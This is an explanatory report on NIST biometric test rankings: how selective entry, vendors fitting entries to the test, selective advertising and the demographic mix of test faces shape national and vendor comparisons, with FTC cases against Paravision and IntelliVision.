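The ranking covered only companies that chose to enter. Kaye reported that Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM did not. Amazon said that it could not separate its face recognition from its cloud platform, which would rule out the sealed library that NIST requires. IBM was still deciding whether to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*. The ranking therefore did not measure four of America's largest technology companies. Their technology was in the test only to the extent that participants had adopted or licensed it, a limit that Grother and colleagues noted in 2018 for all absent organizations. A company's absence is not evidence that its algorithm was strong, since firms that expect to do badly have a reason to stay away.

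Microsoft took part in only one of the two tasks that people were comparing. It led the 2018 identification study when only rank counted, which made it the best at producing lists for investigators. Three Russian and Chinese companies came next in identification, followed by Ever AI, according to Biometric Update. The April 2019 verification table has no Microsoft entry, so Yitu had held first place there without competing against Microsoft. An American could cite the identification ranking and a Chinese journalist the verification ranking, and both would be reporting a real NIST result.

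The number of entrants matters too. Suppose that a country's developers are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance. The best score will rise as more of them enter, because each new entrant is another opportunity for a lucky result. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that all n of them fall below a value x is Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the share of the distribution below x. The expected best score, in standard deviations above the average, is therefore

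E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and the integral runs over all values of x. The result grows quickly at first and then slowly.

| Number of equally good entrants | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

For example, suppose ten algorithms would each miss 1% of genuine pairs in the long run, and each is tested on its own sample of 10,000 pairs. Each will miss about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The best of the ten will miss only 85 on average, so its developer could claim a 15% lead even though all ten are equally accurate. With a hundred such algorithms, the best will miss about 75. The effect is smaller in NIST's test, where every algorithm is run on the same photographs.

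The same arithmetic applies when developers differ in skill. If two countries' developers have the same average skill and the same spread, but one country enters twenty and the other five, the larger group's best entry will on average be about 0.7 standard deviations better than the smaller group's best. The larger group will hold first place four times out of five. Each American company that stayed out therefore reduced the chance of an American first place, even if it was no better than those that entered.

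This cannot explain the Chinese and Russian lead, however. According to Biometric Update, the magazine *Wired* could determine the country of origin of more than 60 entrants, and 19 of them were Russian or Chinese. The other countries together had more than twice as many entrants and so more chances to produce the best one. With equally good groups, a Russian or Chinese firm would have come first about a third of the time. In fact, such firms held the top six places in verification. If 60 developers had landed in a random order, the probability of this would have been

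(19/60) × (18/59) × (17/58) × (16/57) × (15/56) × (14/55) ≈ 0.0005,

or about one in 1,800. The calculation is rough, since someone noticed the pattern first and chose six places to suit it. Still, the Russian and Chinese entrants were clearly stronger on average than the others, at least in the columns that decided the overall order. Whether they were stronger than the companies that stayed away is a separate matter, and no calculation on NIST's table can settle it.

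It is not always clear which country should get credit for a result. In 2018 the Chinese company Yitu had a research laboratory in Silicon Valley, managed by Wu Shuang. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*, on the August 2020 results, treats VisionLabs as Dutch because of where it was based. It also counts Canon's information technology company in Beijing as Chinese, although Canon is a Japanese group. Classifying companies by their founders, owners or the location of their engineers would give different national totals from the same table.

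### Evidence for a real lead

Chinese firms probably had real advantages. Face recognition improves with training on more faces, and the Chinese state collects a great many and pays companies to recognize them. By late 2018 police in Guiyang were using a face recognition system to catch fugitives, according to Feng, and China Merchants Bank let customers withdraw cash with Yitu's technology. Yitu claimed it could search more than a billion records in under three seconds. Russian firms had state customers too. Moscow's police were testing augmented-reality glasses with NTechLab's software, as Biometric Update's *NtechLab reaches leaderboard in less constrained categories of NIST facial recognition test* reported.

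*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies the effect of government data on Chinese face recognition firms. A firm that wins a police contract often gains access to police video. Some agencies have far more surveillance cameras than others, so two firms with similar contracts may receive very different amounts of data. The economists compared the firms' software output before and after such contracts. Firms that had worked for agencies with plenty of video later developed substantially more commercial products than firms that had worked for agencies with little.

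This is the best evidence that state data helped the industry, because it separates the effect of the data from that of the money and prestige that come with any government contract. But the study counts software products and does not measure their accuracy, and it compares Chinese firms only with one another. It supports the view that police data helped Chinese companies grow, and makes it plausible that it also improved their algorithms, but it doesn't show how much of Yitu's lead over American or European rivals came from the data.

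Exports are a more direct sign of a strong national industry than a high NIST ranking, since they require products that customers buy. Researchers at MIT and Harvard found that Chinese companies lead the world in exporting face recognition, according to MIT News. The South China Morning Post reported that dozens of countries, including Singapore, Zimbabwe and Ecuador, had bought Chinese systems by 2019. Exports also depend on price and on which governments a company is willing to serve, so they don't measure accuracy alone. Together with the repeated NIST results, though, they make it unlikely that the Chinese lead of those years was just a product of selective entry. This evidence covers only making and selling face recognition, so it doesn't show a Chinese lead in AI generally.

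The history of Ever AI complicates the contrast between Chinese data and American skill. In November 2018 the San Francisco company announced that it had the highest accuracy of any American participant in the verification test. It soon paired its ranking with a political message, which Biometric Update covered in *Ever AI touts position as Western alternative for AI face recognition*. Its marketing chief, Michael Walton, told Identity Week that a bigger story was how American technology had "caught up with China and Russia", and pointed out that the US government and American businesses were reluctant to use foreign software for sensitive work. Ever AI renamed itself Paravision in 2019, and that September it ranked first on NIST's photographs from child-exploitation cases, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results*.

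Ever AI grew out of a photo storage app called Ever, which gave it access to millions of private pictures. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with the company. The commission alleged that the company had used customers' pictures to develop its face recognition, had misled customers about how the app applied the technology to their pictures, and had kept customers' pictures after they closed their accounts. The order required the company to delete those pictures and the models and algorithms it had built with users' pictures.

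So Paravision, America's answer to the Chinese firms, had also benefited from a large collection of photos of people who had not knowingly offered their faces for this purpose. NIST could not have spotted this, because it does not ask vendors for their training data. Paravision was still among the leaders in 2024, which suggests that its ability did not depend entirely on the models it had to delete. A ranking records how accurate an algorithm is when NIST runs it, but not whether the developer can lawfully keep using it, which affects how long a national lead will last.

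### Suppliers, blacklists and continued participation

American agencies used the ranking but did not choose the firms at the top. Biometric Update reported that the State Department chose Idemia, a French company, to screen passport applications, citing its accuracy in NIST's tests compared with suppliers that were not Russian or Chinese. In the verification results of April 2019, Idemia's better entry ranked 35th on visa photographs at the strict threshold, with an error rate of 2.4% against Yitu's 0.26%. The comparison is not entirely fair to the department, which had made its choice earlier and needed more than one-to-one matching. But it shows how far down the list a buyer may have to go when it cannot trust the leading suppliers.

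The results still mattered to companies that the government was willing to buy from. Benji Hutchinson, who ran federal operations for NEC's American subsidiary, said that agencies "don't make buying decisions without checking with NIST". Ever AI's chief executive, Doug Aley, reported a steady stream of customers after its results came out, including new interest from government. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM later paused or ended work on face recognition, which Asia Society describes as part of a reckoning in the American industry. If American firms withdrew for ethical or commercial reasons, it would look the same in an international ranking as a loss of technical ability.

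By 2019 some members of Congress wanted to bar Chinese and Russian firms from the test. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, drafted an End Support of Digital Authoritarianism Act, which would have excluded companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries that consistently violate human rights. He sent the draft to NIST for comment in May, and the South China Morning Post obtained it through a freedom of information request. Biometric Update's *Biometrics companies from China and Russia could be banned from NIST FRVT* noted that no company from Iran or North Korea appeared ever to have taken part. In an internal email, a NIST official predicted that foreign "bad actors" with access to the test would be a recurring concern, and recalled that the same issue had come up at a Senate hearing in April.

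Supporters of a ban could argue that NIST was giving free publicity and regular measurements of accuracy to companies that helped authoritarian governments watch their citizens. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies warned that the United States would also lose information and money by cutting ties with the companies. He still expected Congress to pass the measure in some form, but it did not become law.

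In August 2020, seven of the top ten verification entries were Chinese, according to Biometric Update. The other three came from VisionLabs, Vocord and Paravision. A ban on Chinese and Russian companies would have moved VisionLabs from second place to first and Paravision to second. The United States would then have appeared almost level with the leader, though no algorithm would have changed.

In October 2019 the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, put Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and other Chinese companies on its Entity List over abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Hikvision had led NIST's verification results on press photographs a month earlier. American firms need a license to export to companies on the list, but the listing did not stop those companies from sending software to NIST. By August 2020 DeepGlint, another Chinese company,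 had taken first place. Dahua came third, and SenseTime and Yitu were outside the top ten but among the top thirty of 146 entries.

By March 2024 the leading firms came from a wider mix of countries. ID Tech's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024) lists the top results on visa photographs at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

| Company | Country | Genuine pairs wrongly rejected |
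|---|---|---|
| Megvii | China | 0.03% |
| Viante | United Arab Emirates | 0.03% |
| Recognito | United Arab Emirates | 0.03% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 0.04% |
| QazSmartVision | Kazakhstan | 0.05% |
| Paravision | United States | 0.05% |

In 10,000 pairs, these rates amount to three, four or five errors. The test was close to saturation on these photographs, meaning that the best systems scored so high that it could barely separate them. A few wrong labels could change the order. In the same table, the Emirates had three of the world's six best entries and Kazakhstan was level with the United States. Hardly anyone would take this as a ranking of nations in AI generally, but many people had reasoned that way about China in 2018.

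Megvii tied for first place a few weeks after the Defense Department had added it to a list of companies accused of supporting the Chinese military. The ranking and the listing can both be right, since the ranking measures the software's accuracy and the listing concerns the company's customers. Lawmakers worry that buyers will confuse the two. In July 2025 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to the director of the FBI, which certifies fingerprint scanners and other biometric devices. The FBI's list included devices from 32 Chinese companies, according to the committee's *Select Committee Asks FBI to Stop Certifying CCP Surveillance Tech* (2025). The leaders argued that these companies could use the FBI's "seal of approval" to sell in the United States and around the world. The 32 included Hikvision, which federal law already barred from government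 contracts.

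## How vendors prepare algorithms for the test

A good NIST result helps a company sell, so developers prepare for the test, as language model developers do for theirs. They can train on images like those in the test, submit a research prototype that is slower or larger than the product, use each set of results to improve the next entry, and advertise only the table in which they lead. NIST's rules allow all of this. Training on similar images and submitting repeatedly can lower the measured error rate by more than the software has improved. Customers may learn little about the product from a prototype's error rate, even if it is correct, and advertising only a favorable table can mislead them even if every figure is right.

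### Training on images like those in the test

Vendors seldom disclose what they train on, so there is better evidence about how they could prepare for a test than about how they do. NIST took the press and amateur photographs in its face test from the internet, and concedes in its February 2020 report that this set is "not truly sequestered". Developers don't know which pictures NIST chose, but a company that gathers faces from the web may have trained on some of them without realizing it.

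A more specific example comes from NIST's tests of software that searches for latent prints, the marks that fingers leave by accident at a crime scene. One of the hidden test sets comes from the Nail to Nail Fingerprint Capture Challenge, a contest for fingerprint-capture devices run by IARPA. NIST released other prints from the contest as Special Database 302, so any developer can train on prints from the same collection. According to NIST's *IARPA N2N (Sequestered)*, nobody in the hidden set appears in the public one. But NIST warns in a footnote that organizations that took part in the contest may have kept exemplar prints, which are taken deliberately, so they might hold prints from people in the hidden set. NIST does not name any company that trained on them.

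Training an algorithm on the same kind of print used in the test should help it with other prints of that kind, but training it on prints from the test subjects' own fingers would raise its score without helping customers.

### Prototypes and products

An algorithm that takes longer to process each image can often be more accurate, and a company may enter both a fast version and a slow one, as NEC did in 2020. Dermalog, a German company, had a similar pair, one much faster at searching and the other much more accurate. A buyer can't judge the fast version from a headline about the accurate one.

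The computing time can be considerable. Neurotechnology's *FRIF TE E1N Evaluation* (2026) describes the Lithuanian company's software, a leading entry in NIST's fingerprint test. The software typically needed 13.3 seconds on a single processor thread to turn ten rolled fingerprints into a template. At that speed, one thread would need 770 days to enroll five million people. A government can buy enough processors to do it in a week, but a small police force might prefer faster software.

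Some companies do submit what they sell. In 2020, NIST tested the algorithm from the then-current software kit of Rank One Computing, now called ROC, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. ROC's recent fingerprint entries also carry the names of numbered product versions. NIST says it has not verified those names, so outsiders can't be sure that customers who buy those versions get the software NIST tested.

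The gap between what NIST tests and what customers use is wider for cloud services. In April 2021 four industry groups, among them the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), urged Congress to modernize NIST's computers. They complained that vendors had to convert their products into a form NIST could run, so NIST could not test some products as customers used them. The complaint was fair, but new computers would not fully solve the problem. An ordinary cloud service runs on the vendor's servers, so NIST would have to send its secret photographs there to test it. The vendor could also change the service the next day, and then nobody could repeat the test. NIST could instead rent cloud machines and run the vendor's software on them, but that software would again be a converted version.

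A vendor can also overstate how much of its product NIST tested. NIST's *FRIF TE Exemplar One-to-Many (FRIF TE E1N)* (2024) says the fingerprint test exercises the algorithms at the core of an identification system, "not the system itself". When ROC (2026) announced its success in that test, it told customers that the test assesses "the entire end-to-end pipeline".

### Learning from each score

A score on hidden data is a fair estimate of accuracy as long as the developer has not used earlier scores from the same data to revise its software. Once it has, the new version is partly fitted to the peculiarities of that sample, and the score begins to overstate the software's accuracy, a problem called adaptive overfitting. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit entries to a public leaderboard.

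A developer with no skill at all can exploit the effect. Suppose a test asks n times whether two photographs show the same person, and the right answer is yes half the time. The developer submits k programs that answer at random, except that each always gives the same answer to the same pair. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer then submits a final program that takes a vote among the k, after reversing the answers of those that scored below 50%. Its measured accuracy will be about

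Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. With 10,000 pairs, the results are as follows.

| Random programs submitted first | Measured accuracy of the final program | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51.7% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% |

A developer can learn about the test from its scores without ever seeing the photographs. Keeping the photographs secret stops the developer from memorizing the test or studying its mistakes image by image, but only a limit on submissions keeps the scores from revealing much. NIST's four-month interval between submissions has allowed a developer about thirty scores since 2017, and that many can't turn a bad algorithm into a good one.

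Advertising the better of two submissions could change the order of the top-ranked algorithms. Suppose a developer submits two equally accurate versions that disagree on 20 of 10,000 pairs, and advertises whichever scores better. On average, the advertised version will show about two fewer errors than its true error rate implies. On NIST's visa photographs in March 2024, two errors in 10,000 separated first place from sixth.

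Blum and Hardt described limits on resubmission and on the precision of published scores as "poorly understood heuristics". NIST limits resubmission but barely limits precision. Its fingerprint results, for instance, give error rates to four decimal places for about 10,000 searches, so a developer can work out exactly how many people its software missed. Blum and Hardt proposed a stricter rule, the Ladder, under which the leaderboard shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A team that makes random changes then learns almost nothing from most of its attempts. Blum and Hardt proved that the posted scores stay accurate even when each submission depends on earlier scores, and tried the method on real entries from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions.

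*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a follow-up, calculates that this protection requires on the order of M/ε³ test samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep the error below ε when a participant holds M accounts. By this formula, halving the permitted error takes eight times as much data, and a participant with ten accounts instead of one makes the test need ten times as much. NIST's signed agreements make multiple accounts harder to obtain than on a website. But NIST could not adopt the Ladder without giving up part of its purpose, because a buyer needs the true error rate of each version, including one that is worse than the last.

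The best-known evidence of the damage done by repeated testing comes from image classification, where researchers had tuned their models for years against the same public test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

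Each percentage point that later, more accurate models gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, these models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The new images were probably a little harder, and classifiers were more sensitive to that than researchers had assumed.

Ranks are therefore more reliable than absolute scores. A face recognition algorithm that misses 0.3% of genuine pairs in NIST's test may miss several times as many on another agency's photographs, but an algorithm that clearly beats another in the test will probably still beat it there. However, the ImageNet result supports this only for new images of the same kind. Yitu, for example, ranked first on visa photographs in April 2019 but 28th on press photographs. A fresh sample could also easily reverse a lead of two or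 three errors.

### ROC's second fingerprint entry

In September 2025 NIST reopened its test of large-scale fingerprint searches after a 13-year break, using the same prints as in 2012. According to NIST's *roc+0002* (2026), ROC submitted its first working entry on 16 December, and NIST updated its report on that entry on 5 January. NIST's *roc+0003* (2026) dates the second entry to 10 May. ROC says it went from a strong start to the best in the world in "just four months", apparently counting from the report on its first entry.

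The table gives the number of people missed per 10,000 searches at an FPIR of 0.001. The index-finger figures come from NIST's *FpVTE 2012—Class A* and its counterpart for the second entry, and the ten-finger figures come from *FpVTE 2012—Class C* and its counterpart.

| Search | People in database | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both index fingers | 1.6 million | 11 | 4 |
| Ten flat prints against flat prints | 5 million | 6 | 5 |
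| Ten flat prints against rolled prints | 5 million | 8 | 8 |
| Ten rolled prints against rolled prints | 5 million | 8 | 9 |

ROC made its largest gain on slaps, which are images of several fingers pressed down together. NIST's *FpVTE 2012—Class B* reports that ROC's first entry missed 64 people in 10,000 from a left-hand slap and 49 from a right-hand slap. ROC says its second entry had the lowest error rate on all 28 slap measures. Neurotechnology's May entry missed 2 in 10,000 from either hand, so ROC must have reduced its 64 misses to 2 or fewer.

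Luck cannot explain a fall that large, and adaptive overfitting is unlikely after a single scored entry. The software had also changed a great deal. Its main library and model files grew from about 174 to 415 megabytes, and the new files included one named for fingerprint detection and another for minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. Because the software has to separate the fingers in a slap before comparing them, better detection would help most with slaps, where ROC had been weakest. ROC may have learned from the first report what to fix, which is a legitimate use of a score.

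The flat ten-finger results are harder to interpret because some labels may be wrong. ROC's first entry failed to rank the right person first in 23 of 10,000 searches with flat prints, but failed to return that person above the strict threshold in only 6. Normally the strict threshold causes more misses. The reversal makes sense if some people are in the database twice, because the software may rank the duplicate record first, which NIST would count as a miss. *Fixing Class C FNIR Values for Recent Algorithms* (Fiumara, 2026) confirmed that NIST suspected such duplicates. NIST had removed the affected searches in a trial and accidentally published the trial figures for five entries, including ROC's. It restored the old figures while it reviewed the images. ROC may have had little room left to improve on a test with a handful of wrong labels.

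ROC may still have trained on prints chosen to resemble the 2012 slaps. NIST could check by running both ROC entries on new slaps. If the second entry had no advantage on prints from new people, taken by the same agencies with the same scanners, ROC would have fitted its algorithm to the particular prints in the test. If the advantage held there but disappeared with other scanners, ROC would have fitted it to one kind of image. An advantage on both sets of prints would be evidence of general improvement. A customer with its own labeled prints could make the same comparison, and would learn more from it than from another first place in the old test.

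ROC contrasted its speed with that of competitors who had been "submitting against these same datasets for over a decade". But NIST had closed the test for most of that time, and other vendors also improved quickly once it reopened. According to Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology, Innovatrics score high marks in NIST fingerprint biometrics test* and later coverage, Innovatrics cut its index-finger error rate sixfold between its September and December 2025 entries. A first entry may contain simple faults that a developer can fix as soon as it has a score.

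### Choosing the table to advertise

ROC called its 28 first places "a clean sweep". Fourteen of them were for searches with both slaps or with a complete set of flat prints. Neurotechnology's software had made no errors in those searches, so ROC could at best have tied for those 14. Neurotechnology claimed first place in most of the test's categories that month, based on results it had reviewed two days before NIST updated ROC's report. Dermalog advertised zero misses on complete flat prints, according to Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark*.

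Thales, a French company, later announced that it had confirmed its "leadership in biometrics" with top results on three measures. On one, its software made no errors, but some rivals' software had also made none. The other two counted how often the software ranked the right person first in ten-finger searches, the measure that duplicate records distort most. Unless NIST had removed the duplicates by then, the vendors' ranking may partly reflect which record of the same person each algorithm happened to put first.

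NIST sometimes publishes a one-page summary that makes this kind of selection easy to see. In September 2025 ROC (2025) announced that its entry in the latent-print test had the industry's best forensic accuracy and fastest searches. NIST's *ROC · ROC SDK v3.9.0* (2025) lists that entry's rankings among the 21 entries.

| Measure | Place |
|---|---|
| Right person among the first five candidates | 1st |
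| Average search time | 2nd |
| Right person first | 4th |
| Right person above a threshold, at an FPIR of 10% | 8th |
| Time to extract features from a latent print | 18th |

The claim about speed has some basis, because the only faster entry was ROC's own from February, according to Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy*. But HiSign, a Chinese company, had the lowest miss rate at a strict threshold on a set of prints from solved FBI cases.

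A vendor can also choose which competitors to compare itself with. ROC has advertised itself as the "#1 Western vendor" for searches with border and kiosk photographs, using charts that leave out non-Western vendors. For one verification result, it added that it was third in the world. In 2020, when seven of the ten leading algorithms were Chinese, it made a similar claim, calling itself the only "Western-friendly" entrant with top marks for both accuracy and efficiency.

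If eleven companies are equally good and NIST publishes ten independent tables, a given company has a 61% chance of leading at least one of them, or 89% if it compares itself with only four of the others. Real tables overlap, so the true figures are lower, but an average company that can choose which tables and competitors to cite can still expect to find a favorable result to advertise.

An American agency that cannot buy Chinese software may reasonably want a ranking that excludes it, but that ranking cannot be used to compare the United States with China.

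### IntelliVision and the Federal Trade Commission

IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, told trade customers that its face recognition had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) checked this claim against NIST's results. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none was among the best 100 by false non-match rate on 19 December 2023. The FTC further alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images, although its website advertised training on millions of faces. The FTC also challenged claims that the software was free of racial and gender bias and that no photograph or video could fool it.

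The commissioners largely agreed on the case. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) left open what "bias" means but supported the charge about accuracy and training data "without reservation". IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by five votes to none in January 2025.

The order lasts at least 20 years. It prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy and requires "competent and reliable testing" behind any claim about it. The order defines this as objective testing by qualified people, with methods that experts generally accept, and does not require the company to use NIST. The company must also record how many images and people it used, where the images came from, and any results that contradict its claim.

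NIST's ranking was the right evidence against IntelliVision's claim to be among the most accurate, but it did not show that the software was bad at its job, which included unlocking home security panels. An algorithm ranked 112th in March 2026 still rejected only about 1% of genuine pairs at a very strict threshold. The complaint also does not establish that NIST tested the version in those panels. The company's rank depended somewhat on the table used. Its 2022 algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of face searches, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, though neither rank would justify the company's claim.

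The FTC charged IntelliVision with making false and unsupported claims, which gives vendors a reason not to contradict NIST's tables. The case gives them much less reason to stop quoting the most flattering table, because a claim to rank first among Western vendors can be true.

### When fitting the test is progress

Vendors can prepare for a test without cheating. NIST's mugshots come from real arrests, so a developer that trains on thousands of similar pictures to rank higher also makes better software for police. ROC makes this argument about the fingerprint test, whose data it calls "operationally realistic". Border agencies search with slaps, so they benefit if ROC's gain carries over to new travellers, whatever ROC's motive was. A prototype can also be useful evidence, because it shows what a company may be able to sell once it has made the software faster.

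The argument fails when the customer's images differ from NIST's. Oosto, which sells face recognition for video surveillance, objected that even NIST's "wild" photographs are fairly clear and well lit, with the camera near face level. A surveillance camera may look down on a crowd. FaceTec, which uses three-dimensional face models, pointed out that NIST tests only flat images, which also excludes Apple's Face ID. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* reports both objections. The limits are real, though each company had a commercial reason to play down a test that did not suit its product.

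Vendors' choices about which kinds of images to prepare for also affect comparisons between countries. NIST chose its images mainly for the needs of American agencies. A company that put most of its effort into street cameras in Chinese cities could have excellent software for that work but only an average ranking in NIST's tables, below a rival that concentrated on American visa photographs.

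## Error rates by country of birth and the choice of test faces

The people in NIST's photographs can also affect a ranking, because most algorithms confuse strangers from some parts of the world far more often than strangers from others. NIST IR 8280, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), gives results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, which NIST ran on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Most of the algorithms were weaker on East Asian faces, but several Chinese ones were not, so the mix of faces in a test can favor one country's developers over another's.

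Public debate at the time relied heavily on two MIT studies in which commercial software often got the sex of Black women wrong. That software guesses a person's sex from one photograph, whereas face recognition compares two photographs. Grother and colleagues complained that people had cited the MIT results as evidence about face recognition, which the MIT studies had not tested. Their study was the first to measure differences between groups in searches as well as in one-to-one comparisons.

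### Four collections of photographs

All four collections came from US government agencies.

| Collection | Image quality | What NIST knew about each person |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots taken in the United States | Good | Age, sex, race |
| Applicants for immigration benefits | Good | Age, sex, country of birth |
| Visa applicants | Good | Age, sex, country of birth |
| Travellers at border crossings | Poorer | Age, sex, country of birth |

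NIST had to use country of birth as a proxy for race in three of the collections. It therefore limited itself to 24 countries, in seven regions, that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration. The proxy is crude, since a country such as Nigeria has many ethnic groups. But error rates by country are useful in themselves, because a border agency can read a traveller's country of birth in the passport.

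In the main experiment, each of 126 verification algorithms compared about 442,000 application photographs with a similar number showing other people. That made 195 billion comparisons per algorithm, and every match was an error. NIST had set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000, on American mugshots, and it used the same threshold for all countries. Real systems also usually have one threshold for everybody. Many academic studies choose a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same FMR, which hides the differences in FMR that NIST was looking for.

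A test that pairs strangers at random makes an algorithm look more secure than it is, because an impostor with a stolen passport would probably choose one whose owner was of the same sex and about the same age. When NIST paired people of the same sex, age group and country, the FMR within each country was more than ten times higher than with random pairs.

### False positives and false negatives

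False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

An algorithm from Imperial College London wrongly matched 0.0046% of same-sex pairs born in Poland and 0.24% of those born in Vietnam, about fifty times the rate for Poland. Across most algorithms, false match rates were lowest for Eastern Europeans and highest for East Asians and for West and East Africans. Rates were two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. Among American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates.

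These factors are so large partly because the thresholds are strict. If the similarity scores for pairs of strangers follow a normal distribution, a threshold that one pair in 33,000 passes is about four standard deviations above the average. In a group whose average score is one standard deviation higher, about one pair in 770 passes the same threshold, or 43 times as many. Real scores may not follow this curve exactly, but a modest difference in average scores can still cause a very large difference in error rates.

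False negatives depended more on the photographs. Among mugshots, algorithms missed Asian people and American Indians most often and Black people least often. In border photographs, the algorithms generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than others. Grother and colleagues attributed the change to image quality. Police had standardized their cameras and lighting to suit both dark and light skin, and border officers had not. They also said the mugshot result might come from differences between groups in the time between photographs, because ageing causes many misses. An agency may be able to reduce its false negatives with better cameras. The differences in false positives appeared even in excellent photographs, so they are better evidence about the algorithms.

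### The developer's country

Several Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on East Asian faces, in some cases lower than on white faces. NIST's East Asian examples include Hikvision, Dahua, Yitu and Tencent from China and Toshiba from Japan. The table compares Yitu's algorithm with Imperial's on pairs of men aged 35 to 50 from the same country. The numbers, converted from NIST's logarithmic charts, are the average number of pairs of strangers per false match, so higher is better.

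| Men born in | Imperial College London | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 30,000 | 31,000 |
| China | 980 | 34,000 |
| Japan | 1,100 | 7,200 |
| Vietnam | 680 | 9,100 |
| Philippines | 780 | 3,400 |
| Nigeria | 2,100 | 9,100 |
| Somalia | 150 | 400 |

The two algorithms were almost equally good at telling Polish men apart, but Imperial's mistook one Chinese man for another about 35 times as often as Yitu's. A Chinese agency that bought Imperial's software and kept the threshold NIST had set on American mugshots would have had about 30 times as many false matches as it expected.

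Yitu's algorithm did well on Chinese faces without losing accuracy on European ones, and it also did better than Imperial's on African faces. But its false match rate was ten times as high for Filipino men as for Chinese men, so "East Asian" is too broad a description of its strength.

The usual explanation is training data. A neural network trained on few Vietnamese faces may learn too little about how they differ, and produce similar templates for two different people. A Chinese company probably has many more Chinese faces to train on than a British university does.

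NIST offered this explanation cautiously. Grother and colleagues treated a developer's location as a proxy for the races in its training data, cited a 2011 study that had noted the same pattern, and called the observation "potentially important" for reducing the differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results last updated in March 2025, says only that differences in false positives "can occur" because a group is under-represented in training. The 2019 report states that NIST did not analyze cause and effect. Testing the explanation properly would require training the same network several times, changing only the share of faces from each region.

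Other results in the study are compatible with the explanation but do not confirm it. Almost all algorithms, wherever their developers were based, had FMRs close to the target on Eastern Europeans and their highest rates on Somalis. Perhaps developers everywhere had plenty of white faces, for example from photo collections on the web, and hardly any Somali ones. NIST considered and rejected wrong labels and chance as explanations for the Somali result. Many of the Somali women wore headscarves, but rates were also high for the men, who almost never wore anything on their heads. Without the training data, though, one can explain almost any pattern by assuming that developers had many faces of one group and few of another.

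### How the order of two algorithms can reverse

A difference in false matches can change a ranking that counts only misses. NIST compares algorithms at the same overall FMR, so an algorithm with many false matches in one group needs a higher threshold, which makes it miss more genuine pairs in every group.

Two hypothetical algorithms, A and B, are tested on pairs of faces that are either all European or all East Asian. At its starting threshold, A wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of European strangers and one in 1,000 pairs of East Asian strangers, and it misses 0.2% of genuine pairs in each group. B wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers in each group and misses 0.5% of genuine pairs. The tester requires an overall false match rate of one in 100,000.

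B already meets the requirement, whatever the mix of faces. If a share q of the pairs of strangers is East Asian, A's overall FMR is

(1 − q)/100,000 + q/1,000 = (1 + 99q)/100,000,

so A's threshold has to rise until its false matches fall by a factor of 1 + 99q. Suppose that A's misses double each time its false matches fall tenfold. This is realistic, since Yitu's 2018 entry missed 0.1% of visa pairs at an FMR of one in 10,000 and 0.4% at one in a million. A's miss rate is then

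0.2% × 2^(log₁₀(1 + 99q)).

| East Asian share of pairs | A misses | B misses | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 0.50% | A |
| 10% | 0.41% | 0.50% | A |
| 50% | 0.65% | 0.50% | B |
| 90% | 0.78% | 0.50% | B |

The order reverses when about 20% of the pairs are East Asian. An American agency and a Chinese one could test the same two products carefully, reach different conclusions about which was better, and both be right for their own travellers. A rank therefore depends on the test population as well as the algorithm.

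A's first place in the 10% test also hides a large difference in error rates between groups. At the threshold that meets the overall target, A wrongly matches about one in 11,000 East Asian pairs but one in 1.1 million European pairs. A buyer in East Asia who relied on the overall figure would get about nine times as many false matches as expected.

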